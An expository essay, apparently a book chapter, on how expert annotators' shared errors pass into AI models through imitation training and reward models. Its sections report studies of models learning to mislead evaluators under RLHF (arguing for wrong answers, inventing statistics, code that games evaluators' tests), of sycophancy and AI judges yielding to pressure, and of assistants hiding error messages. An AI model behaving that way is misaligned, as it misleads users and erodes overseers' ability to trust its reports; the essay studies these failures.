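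AI judges have a similar weakness. Wu told fifteen language models from 2024 and 2025 that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine nearly always corrected this false claim when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the reasoning was removed and only the choice remained, one model's rate of accepting the claim rose from 1.5% to 52%. When a user openly pressed the models to reconsider, most gave in, with a median rate of 91% across the thirteen models that Wu tested cleanly.

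Wu also reversed some of the labels in a training set to test how unreliable labels affect reward models. With 10% reversed, the smaller of two models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on held-out comparisons. But reversing about 16% was enough to halve the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers. A developer who monitored only accuracy could easily miss this effect.

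Some precautions take little effort. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator 5% to 8% of the items twice, with at least 20 others in between, and allowing "unsure" as an answer. These checks catch annotators who have no settled view, but experts on a contested question usually have one. A decision theorist who has defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem for twenty years will prefer the two-boxing answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary for a valid judgement but not sufficient.

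### Why agreement is not accuracy

Kraus and Kroll retell a cautionary story about researchers who classified television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers worked hard to get their coders to agree, and succeeded, but ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of domestic mishaps, in the same category as a crime drama full of fights. Although the coders had applied the rules reliably, few viewers would have accepted the result as a measure of violence.

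A little arithmetic shows why agreement can't reveal a mistake of this kind. Suppose each question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and two annotators independently get it right with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

p² + (1 − p)²

If two annotators independently choose between two answers and each is right 70% of the time, they agree 58% of the time. They would agree just as often if each were right only 30% of the time. On these assumptions, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators is consistent with each being right either 84% or 16% of the time. For ordinary prompts, we can rule out 16% by looking at the answers and seeing that the annotators did better, but we can't make that check on a contested question.

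Condorcet's theorem implies that enlarging a panel of independent annotators makes its majority more likely to be correct if each annotator is right more than half the time, and less likely if each is right less than half the time. With eleven annotators who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is correct about 92% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is correct about 25% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them. With 101 annotators at 40%, the figure falls to about 2%.

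The theorem also needs the judges to err independently, and experts rarely do, because they share teachers, textbooks and favourite examples. Suppose the errors of any two annotators have a correlation of ρ (rho). Averaging the scores of n such annotators reduces random error only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Ten annotators whose errors correlate at 0.3 count as about 2.7. A hundred count as about 3.3, which is also the most that any number of them can reach.

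Correlated errors also make majority votes less accurate. Suppose eleven annotators all repeat the same textbook on three questions in ten and answer the rest independently, and that the textbook and each annotator are right 70% of the time. Any two annotators' errors then correlate at 0.3. The majority is right about 86% of the time, compared with 92% if the annotators answered every question independently. Adding more annotators who use the same textbook cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 91%.

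Follow-up studies of patients give some idea of p for judgements of suicide risk. A 2016 meta-analysis by Large and colleagues, which Jafari and colleagues cite, found that clinicians predicted suicide only marginally better than chance.

### Whom to recruit

The best argument for specialists is that they catch errors other people miss. In one of Wu's swapped trials, a worker praised an answer as "specific and accurate" even though it stated that Lucifer is a planet. An answer about Newcomb's problem might claim that taking both boxes causes the predictor to have left the closed box empty. Many lay annotators would accept this because it sounds reasonable. A decision theorist would see that it confuses evidence with cause, because the predictor acted before anyone chose. Even experts who disagree about which boxes to take would mark it down, so their judgement is valuable here. A pool without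 them would reward fluent mistakes, and if most lay annotators miss a mistake, hiring more of them makes the majority verdict more likely to be wrong.

Generalists are cheaper and easier to find, and for some purposes they judge better. Specialists can overlook a missing step that would leave an ordinary reader stuck, because they fill it in themselves. If the assistant is for the public, ordinary readers are also better than specialists at judging whether its explanation is clear or its tone condescending. A developer can use both groups, as long as the specialists' verdicts on errors stay separate from the readers' verdicts on clarity. If the developer combines them into one preference, a well-written but wrong answer can beat a correct but dense one.

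The next choice is between a few careful annotators and many quick ones. Many annotators help most with slips, such as misreading a line or clicking the wrong button, because different people's slips are mostly unrelated. If errors correlate at only 0.05, a hundred annotators are equivalent to about 17 independent ones. At 0.3, the first ten annotators provide most of the possible benefit, and the money is better spent on giving a few people time to follow a long argument to the end. However, a small pool risks building its own blind spots into the dataset. One researcher can end up supplying almost all the ratings, as happened with a dataset of arguments discussed later.

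The hardest decision is whether to recruit annotators from one school of thought or several. Recruiting from one school gives consistent labels and a model with a coherent approach. Jafari and colleagues think this can work for a tool with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, where the developer can favour clinicians whose philosophy suits the setting. They think it is risky for a general assistant, because there is no way to know whether the next user is idly curious or in danger.

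Drawing annotators from several schools of thought makes it more likely that someone will notice a bad argument. It can also add independent information. Thirty annotators from one school, with errors correlated at 0.3, provide about as much information as 3 independent annotators. Ten from each of three schools, with the same correlation within each school, provide about as much as 8 if the schools' errors are unrelated. This doesn't apply to the question that defines the schools. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers are right exactly when two-boxers are wrong, so the split in their votes only reflects how many of each the developer invited.

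For a mixed pool, Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their framework before they start and storing it with their ratings. Training methods that keep minority preferences can use this record, and the separate ratings can't be recovered from a single averaged score. The main danger is that a developer will treat low agreement as a fault to remove. If the developer of our panel dropped everyone who disagreed with the majority, as a routine quality filter might, the three experts who preferred B would be removed. Agreement would rise to 100%, but the developer would have learned nothing more about Newcomb's problem.

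## Learning from expert demonstrations

Suppose that instead of voting, our ten experts each write an answer to Newcomb's problem for a model to imitate. Seven argue for taking both boxes and three for taking only the closed one. The model can learn much more decision theory from these answers than from ten votes. Whether it also learns the experts' mistakes depends largely on whether they make the same ones.

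### What imitation training rewards

Before a language model writes each word, it gives a probability to every word that could come next. In imitation training, the developer shows the model an expert's answer up to some point, checks the probability it gave to the expert's next word, and adjusts the model to raise that probability. The training reduces a quantity that engineers call the cross-entropy loss:

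loss = −(sum, over the expert's words, of log P(word | everything before it))

Where the expert wrote "both", that word adds 1.39 to the loss if the model gave it a 25% chance, and 0.69 if the model gave it a 50% chance.

The training objective includes the expert's words and the probabilities the model assigns to them, but has no term for whether the words are true. If an expert writing about Newcomb's problem mistakenly says that the predictor fills the boxes after you choose, training makes the model more likely to produce that sentence, just as it would with a true one.

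The model also learns to leave out what the experts leave out. Probabilities add up to 100%, so making the experts' words more likely makes other words less likely. Some decision theorists hold a third view of Newcomb's problem, that you should choose as if your choice also determined what the predictor's model of you does. If none of the ten experts mentions this view, training on their answers makes the model less likely to bring it up, even if the view appeared in the data from its first stage of training.

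With enough data and a perfect fit, the model matches the experts' proportions, generating arguments for two boxes 70% of the time and for one box 30% of the time.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

Suppose five experts each answer the same large set of questions with correct answers, and each expert gets 90% of them right. Each might err on a different tenth of the questions, or all five might give the same wrong answers to the same tenth.

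In the first pool, half the questions have five correct demonstrations and the other half have four correct ones and one wrong one. A model that reproduces these proportions is always right on the first half and right 80% of the time on the second, so it is right 90% of the time overall, no better than any of its teachers. But a model that always gives the most common answer is right on every question, because at most one demonstration per question is wrong. In the second pool, questions with wrong demonstrations have no correct ones, so both models are right 90% of the time and confidently wrong on the rest.

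In a third pool, which falls between these two, three experts give the same wrong answers on one tenth of the questions, and the other two are each wrong on a separate tenth.

| How the five experts err | Average agreement between two experts | Model that keeps the proportions | Model that gives the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each on a different tenth | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Three on one tenth, two on separate tenths | 86% | 90% | 90% |
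| All on the same tenth | 100% | 90% | 90% |

A developer who chose the pool with the highest agreement would choose the one whose errors can't be removed. In the middle pool, always giving the most common answer corrects the mistakes of the two experts who err alone, but it also discards the two correct demonstrations on each question that the other three got wrong.

Developers control this choice through a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model picks words according to the probabilities it has learned. As the temperature falls towards zero, it almost always picks the most likely word. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With four correct demonstrations against one wrong one, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of the correct answer from 80% to 94%. But the same setting raises the chance of the two-box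 answer from 70% to about 84%, whether or not the seven experts are right.

### How a model can outplay its teachers

Chess provides a real case of errors cancelling out. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on text records of games from the website Lichess. The models never saw the board or the rules, and learned to play by predicting the next characters in a game's record. Each model saw only games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, above the rating of every player they learned from. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence.

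They also proved that low temperature is necessary in their basic setting. A perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 acts as though it picked one of its experts at random for each answer, so on average it can't do better than the best of them. Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote. Weak players may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder, but they blunder in different ways, so the good move often has the most support. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions.

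The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated player by more than slips. They found that moves in the same position varied less in the higher-rated games, which fits this explanation. The evidence is limited to three datasets and to positions common enough to compare. The researchers caution that the effect only removes errors, and that they have no evidence that the model finds solutions a human expert couldn't.

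A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), shows how much accuracy a model can gain when experts' errors cancel out. Its simulated experts each knew some of the facts about a world of fictional people and places. When 100 experts were each right about only 20% of the facts, a model trained on their writing and sampled at a temperature of zero answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

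This is consistent with Condorcet's theorem, which concerns choices between two options. When each judge is right less than half the time on such a choice, a majority vote becomes less accurate as the panel grows. In Abreu and colleagues' experiment, about 20 experts gave the right answer to a typical question while the other 80 were spread over many wrong ones, so the right answer was still the most common. With only one wrong answer available, all 80 would have given it. Newcomb's problem is much closer to this two-option case, because nearly everyone who misses the right answer, if there is one, gives the same wrong answer.

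Abreu and colleagues note that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, so a majority vote won't always help. They describe another way for a model to surpass individual experts, which works when experts write more often about what they know. If lawyers write most of the answers about law and cryptographers write most of the answers about codes, a model can learn each subject from the people who know it best. In their experiments, this worked even when each expert knew only a small fraction of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they kept closely to their own areas. Experts on a contested question can't divide the work this way, because they claim expertise on the same question, as one-boxers and two-boxers do on Newcomb's problem.

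### When the falsehood is common

Language models from around 2020 repeated errors shared by many of the writers they learned from. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception or superstition. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if the model's training text makes it likely. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access who answered a sample of 250.

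Larger models were generally less truthful. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck. We would expect this if imitation causes the falsehoods, because a larger model predicts human text more accurately, including the superstitions.

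Lin and colleagues had tested their early questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently got right, so the results might instead reflect some quirk of large models unrelated to misconceptions. They checked this by asking questions with the same sentence structure but no misconception to trigger. Larger models did better on these, which makes imitation the more likely cause.

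These scores no longer describe the best models. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 revision, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably performed close to a human baseline on a version with two answer choices. The revision followed *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), which showed that simple rules could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) also reports checking the reference answers against sources such as government agencies and updating 238 of the 817 entries because correct answers were missing or out of date.

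Models can learn to avoid common falsehoods, and Lin and colleagues proposed training them on goals other than imitating web text. But they could build their test only because reliable sources contradict the misconceptions it covers. Physicists writing such a test in 1880 would have included the aether in the reference answers, and a model that repeated this error would have scored well.

### Strong students and weak supervisors

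A large model already knows so much before it sees any expert's demonstration that it might understand what the expert is getting at and ignore the mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI by using weak models in place of human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. They then calculated how much of the gap the student had closed:

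performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

Students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, recovery could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size but was near zero with the smallest supervisors. Results were weakest on the task that matters most for human feedback, predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred, which is the job of a reward model. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on that task.

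The students also copied their supervisors' errors. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it on 75% of questions, at least 15% of the student's answers must repeat the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found such agreement, noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, as it began to fit the errors. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on language tasks, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also advises against training the student too long on weak labels.

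Larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues reduced copying further by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On contested questions, though, a model's own predictions also come largely from human writing, so making it more confident in them could strengthen an error that the labels share with the wider literature.

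Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model may copy human errors more readily than the small-model errors in their experiment. Its training data includes few examples of small models' mistakes, so it may have difficulty imitating them. But the data also includes a vast amount of human writing, from which the model can probably learn to predict our mistakes much better.

Later work has tried to explain which errors a student copies. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier theory: the student can represent more than its teacher, its training constrains it more, or its training stops before it has absorbed the errors. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) consider several supervisors at once and prove, for a simple class of models, that a student inherits only the part of the supervisors' errors that it can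 represent. In their example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, yet the student's error is 3 after learning from one group and 6 after learning from the other.

Their other result applies directly to expert panels. Suppose three experts estimate a quantity at 10, 12 and 14. If the true value is 12, their errors are −2, 0 and 2. If it is 20, their errors are −10, −8 and −6. The experts disagree by the same amounts in both cases, so their disagreements can't reveal the shared average error of −8 in the second. Li and Cai show that this can make it impossible to know whether a student will improve on its supervisors, even with unlimited unlabelled examples. Some questions with known answers can provide the missing information. The proofs cover linear models, which are far simpler than large language models, but the arithmetic of shared error is the same for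 any model.

### Learning without demonstrations

A developer might try to train without demonstrations if they contain errors. DeepMind (2017) explains that its program AlphaGo, the first to beat a world champion at Go, initially learned from thousands of games by amateurs and professionals. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, starting with random moves.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compared AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play, with a network of the same design trained to imitate strong human players. The imitator was better at predicting experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. After about three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days,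 won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which used essentially the same method but also human data. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard human sequences of moves, then came to favor some previously unknown variations.

In Go, predicting experts' moves and playing well were different goals. AlphaGo Zero could train directly to play well because the rules determine the winner. After each game, the program scored the final position and adjusted itself to predict the winner and to choose moves more like those its own search favoured, so unusual moves didn't need an expert's approval. A World Economic Forum (2017) article stresses that this training also required accurate simulation of millions of games, which is rarely possible outside tightly constrained settings.

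Newcomb's problem is easy to simulate. A program could play a million rounds against a reliable predictor and would learn to take one box if its score were the money it won. But two-boxers would reject that scoring rule, because they deny that the choice that leaves people richer is the rational one. A developer could instead have two copies of a model argue opposite sides, but someone would have to judge which copy won, and the experts would disagree about that too.

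### When expert answers prove wrong

Even when a question has one definite answer, experts can make many mistakes in writing reference answers. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted to test AI models. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI thought most of the flags were valid and began a full human review.

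Errors were more common than first estimated. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 of the original 350 and removing another 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Models ranked similarly on the corrected set but scored higher across the board, which suggests that the old version had marked some correct answers as wrong.

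FrontierMath is a test, not a training set, but training a model to imitate its original answers would have taught the model the errors too. The problems are exceptionally difficult, so we shouldn't expect experts to be wrong 42% of the time elsewhere. Still, FrontierMath shows that many errors can remain despite expertise and vetting.

Epoch AI could find these errors because, when a model disagreed with a reference answer, a mathematician could work through the problem and see which was right. No such calculation could settle a disagreement between a model and all ten of our experts about Newcomb's problem. The experts might share an error or the model might have made one, and neither a human reviewer nor another model could tell us which.

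### Collecting better demonstrations

The most useful precaution is to collect demonstrations from rival schools of thought, since one will often mention what another leaves out. The developer should include each writer's school in the prompt during training, because without that label the model learns only how often each conclusion appears. With it, the model can learn to give the best argument for either one-boxing or two-boxing in Newcomb's problem when asked.

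Experts should write out their reasoning, because several demonstrations may depend on the same argument. If seven experts choose two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and all rely on one principle, an objection to that principle applies to all seven demonstrations. Reviewers can also check written reasoning when they can't check the conclusion.

Experts can then mark the steps that their rivals would reject. A two-boxer's demonstration might go as follows:

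- The predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty.
- Whatever the closed box contains, taking both boxes gives you a thousand dollars more than taking only that one.
- A choice is rational if it causes the best outcome, given what is already fixed. (Disputed)
- So you should take both boxes.

One-boxers accept the first two steps and reject the third. The developer can train the model to state the first two as facts and to attribute the third, as in "Causal decision theorists hold that...". Experts in both camps can judge whether that sentence describes the view fairly, even though nobody can settle whether the view is correct. The model should also attribute the final step, because it depends on the third. A model trained this way explains the positions without choosing between them, which may disappoint a user who wanted advice.

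The developer can test for shared errors using questions settled after the experts wrote their demonstrations. These might include a forecast whose date has passed, a medical dispute that a large trial has resolved, or a conjecture that someone has since proved. The model's other training data must also predate the answer, or the model may reproduce the answer from that data.

An overall accuracy score would not show the developer whether the model has inherited the experts' errors. Suppose most of the experts were wrong on 40 of the test's 200 questions. If the model repeats their answer on 36 of those 40, it has largely inherited their errors. If it does so on only 15, it is drawing on something besides the demonstrations. Forty questions is a small sample, however, and settled questions may differ from those that remain open.

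## Learning from rankings and corrections

Rankings can teach a model things that demonstrations by the same people never would, because annotators can recognise good answers that they couldn't have written. But people choose answers for being clear, confident, familiar or flattering as well as for being right, and the reward model learns only from their choices.

### What the scores reward

Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, each comparison contributes the logarithm of the probability that the scores give to the annotator's actual choice. Training raises the total:

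log-likelihood = sum, over all comparisons, of log(1 / (1 + e^−(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)))

Suppose annotators compare two answers about a drug dose. One confidently states the wrong dose. The other gives the right dose but hedges it with remarks about the patient's weight and kidney function. Three annotators in ten spot the error and always reject the wrong answer. The other seven find it clearer and choose it 93% of the time, so the wrong answer wins 65% of all comparisons.

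With a hundred comparisons, the log-likelihood is highest, at −64.7, when the wrong answer scores 0.62 above the right one. It falls to −69.3 if the scores are equal and to −83.3 if the right answer scores 0.62 higher. The fitting has worked correctly, because the 0.62 gap accurately reflects how often these annotators choose the wrong answer.

More labels from the same pool of annotators only give a more precise estimate of how much the pool favours the wrong answer. With 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.21 to 1.03. With 10,000, it runs from 0.58 to 0.66.

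A reward model is trained on many different pairs and learns which features of an answer make annotators more likely to choose it. This can hide the problem. Suppose annotators choose the more confident of two equally correct answers 80% of the time, and the correct one of two equally confident answers 68% of the time. In Bradley–Terry terms, confidence adds 1.39 to an answer's score and correctness adds 0.75. If the developer tests a reward model with these scores on pairs with the same tone, it will pick the correct answer every time. But it still scores a confident wrong answer above a hedged right one, and predicts that annotators will choose the wrong one about 65% of the time. A language model trained on these scores gets the highest score when it is both confident and correct, but when it can't find the correct answer, it can still gain 1.39 by sounding confident.

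### Approval and correctness in a controlled test

To test whether this happens with real people, researchers need tasks whose correct answers they know but their evaluators don't. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In the first task, a model answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For each question, it chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers. In the second task, a model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed every test the dataset had for that problem, 34 on average.

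Wen and colleagues first trained each model to imitate good answers, then optimised it against a reward. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about these passages and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward matched human judgements nearly as well as two people's judgements matched each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

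They then asked people to judge answers from before and after this optimisation, without saying which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgements. An answer counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident it was right.

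| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

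Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column gives the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approve. Wen and colleagues measured it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after, so the rise can't be due to the model failing different questions. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

Evaluators took at least as much care after optimisation as before. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the optimised model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after optimisation, so the result isn't due to a few gullible people.

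Before optimisation, the reading-comprehension model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. After optimisation, it argued consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The optimised programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

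Wen and colleagues tried to catch such answers with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It did little better than chance on their model, although it had worked almost perfectly on one that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

An appendix reports results for models trained on the true reward instead, which they received only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. People judged a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. False positives increased much less than with the original reward. On the reading task, the reward didn't depend on how well the model explained its answers, so its explanations were unconvincing and evaluators often marked "unsure". On programming, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. A developer who chose among the models by approval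 would generally have picked the ones that hadn't learned the task.

### What a rerun found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran part of the experiment and found serious problems in the code. The code cut each story to 482 tokens before giving it to the model being trained. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened training stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given no story at all. Both models therefore had little chance of telling right answers from wrong ones, so the model being trained could only learn to sound right. In the rerun, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

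They then gave both models the full stories. This required a newer model that could read that much text, and they also let it reason before answering. With the general reward model, which was based on Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they hid the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

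Wen and colleagues answer in the same post that they left the stories out deliberately. They argue that people can't check a long article in a few minutes, and that the reward models were meant to share that limit. They also say that cutting text to length is common practice, and that they never rewarded the models for deceiving people. But their paper mentions neither the cuts nor the missing stories, and describes the training as standard. A reader commenting on the forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, points out that other researchers have therefore cited the result as a natural example of misbehaviour.

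The critics are right that the effect sizes in the table are weak evidence about ordinary training. But they did not repeat the human study, in which people approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. Their criticism also affects the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The appendix also contains slight evidence against the claim that the reading model had no way of being right, since it answered correctly more often when the true answers supplied the reward. It may have learned which sorts of option tend to be correct without needing the story.

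The faulty set-up, which lacked the story, is in some ways more relevant to contested questions. Accuracy rose in the rerun because both models had the story and could compare an argument with it. No such text exists for Newcomb's problem. A reward model can check whether an answer describes the boxes correctly, but it has to score the conclusion mostly by what annotators found convincing. The comparison isn't exact, because a careful reader can check many steps of a philosophical argument but can hardly check claims about a story without the text.

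### Agreement, assurance and familiarity

Annotators respond partly to whether an answer agrees with the user. Developers call a model sycophantic if it endorses a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) found this behaviour in five leading assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, annotators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. People and reward models tended to prefer a truthful answer to a well-written one that confirmed a user's mistake, but they did not always do so.

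A weak preference for agreement is enough to push a model in that direction. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that the direction depends on a covariance between endorsing the user's belief and scoring well, taken over the answers the model gives before optimisation. If every answer either endorses the belief or doesn't, the covariance is

share that endorse × share that don't × (average score of endorsing answers − average score of the rest)

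Both shares are positive, so the direction depends only on which average is higher. Suppose annotators choose the endorsing answer in just 55% of comparisons, which gives it a lead of about 0.2. If the model starts by endorsing the user's belief 40% of the time, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.048, which is positive, so optimisation makes endorsement more common.

Sycophancy is harder to spot on a contested question, where an answer that agrees with the user may also be the correct one. But a developer can test for it without knowing which answer is right. For example, one user says they would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, another says they would take one, and both ask the model which choice is rational. If the model agrees with both users, its answer depends on what the user believes rather than on the arguments.

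An assertive tone and length also mislead people. Wen and colleagues cite Hosking and colleagues, who found that people approved flawed answers that sounded assertive, and Kabir and colleagues, who found the same for long-winded ones. Assertiveness is a particular problem when experts disagree, because an answer that admits the disagreement will usually sound less sure than one that ignores it.

Annotators also tend to prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and attribute it to a tendency, documented in cognitive psychology, to favour what one has met before. They verified the bias in preference datasets and argue that it is a major reason trained models give such similar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains in a review of this work that annotators tend to prefer answers to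 which the original language model already assigned high probability, even when choosing between equally correct answers. Collecting more preferences or estimating them perfectly would therefore preserve the bias.

Suppose an answer's score includes 0.3 times the natural logarithm of its probability under the original model. An answer ten times as likely as its rival then gains about 0.69, enough to win two comparisons in three if the answers are otherwise equal. An answer defending the rarer third view of Newcomb's problem, the one about the predictor's model of you, would start with this disadvantage regardless of the quality of its argument.

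Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the trained model for a range of answers with a probability for each, which restores some variety without retraining. But the probabilities come from the model itself, so they do not indicate which answer is correct. Training also does not always narrow the range of a model's answers. In the 2026 review's own experiments, some models' output was more varied than the human writing it was compared with, depending on the dataset.

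### Seeing only part of what happened

In the cases so far, the evaluators could in principle have examined everything relevant. But when an AI system acts on a computer or searches the web, people often judge it from a short summary or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide the error messages.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 to the user and a failure with a visible error is worth 0. A failure with a hidden error is worth −5, because the user won't know that anything needs fixing. An evaluator who sees no error message thinks there is an 80% chance the installation worked, and so values it at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7. The evaluator therefore scores a hidden failure 7 points higher than a visible one, even though it is worth 5 points less to the user.

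Lang and colleagues analyse the general case mathematically. If evaluators saw everything and chose as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, unlimited comparisons would reveal how much they valued each outcome, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. If evaluators see only part of what happens, standard training learns how good each outcome looks to someone with their beliefs. A system that is best by this measure may actually do worse than it could. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always produce the same log, a system that falls short in this way looks better than it is (deceptive inflation), sacrifices real value to make a good impression (overjustification), or does both. An assistant that filled the log with needless reassuring detail would be an example of overjustification.

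The proof doesn't require the assistant to intend any deception. It falsely assumes that people choose consistently given their beliefs, but Lang and colleagues expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. The discrepancy would disappear on average if the evaluator knew exactly how the assistant behaved, including how often it hid errors, but the researchers consider this unrealistic.

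Our ten experts see all of answers A and B, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. It would apply if the model had surveyed the literature where the experts couldn't see it and reported only the papers that supported its conclusion. Lang and colleagues also note that evaluators may miss a falsehood because they don't fully understand what they see. An expert with three minutes to judge a twenty-page argument is in much the same position as the evaluator with the clean log.

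### Allowing for unreliable annotators

Developers can try to design reward models that account for annotators sometimes being unreliable. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry formula for how well an annotator's choice is likely to match what they value. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted model gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than existing methods did.

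A simple adjustment of this kind multiplies the gap between the scores by a reliability r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r × (score of A − score of B)))

When r is close to 0, the choice is nearly random and the reward model learns little from it. When r is 1, the formula is the usual one. This helps if the developer knows which choices to trust. For example, if pharmacists label some questions about doses and the general public labels the rest, the model can learn how much correctness matters by relying mainly on the pharmacists' choices.

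But r only describes noise, so it can't account for an error that the annotators share. Suppose the developer in the earlier example suspects the annotators are unreliable and sets r to 0.5 for all of them. The wrong dose still wins 65% of comparisons. Noisier choices would produce that result only if the answers' scores were further apart, so lowering r increases the wrong answer's estimated lead from 0.62 to 1.24.

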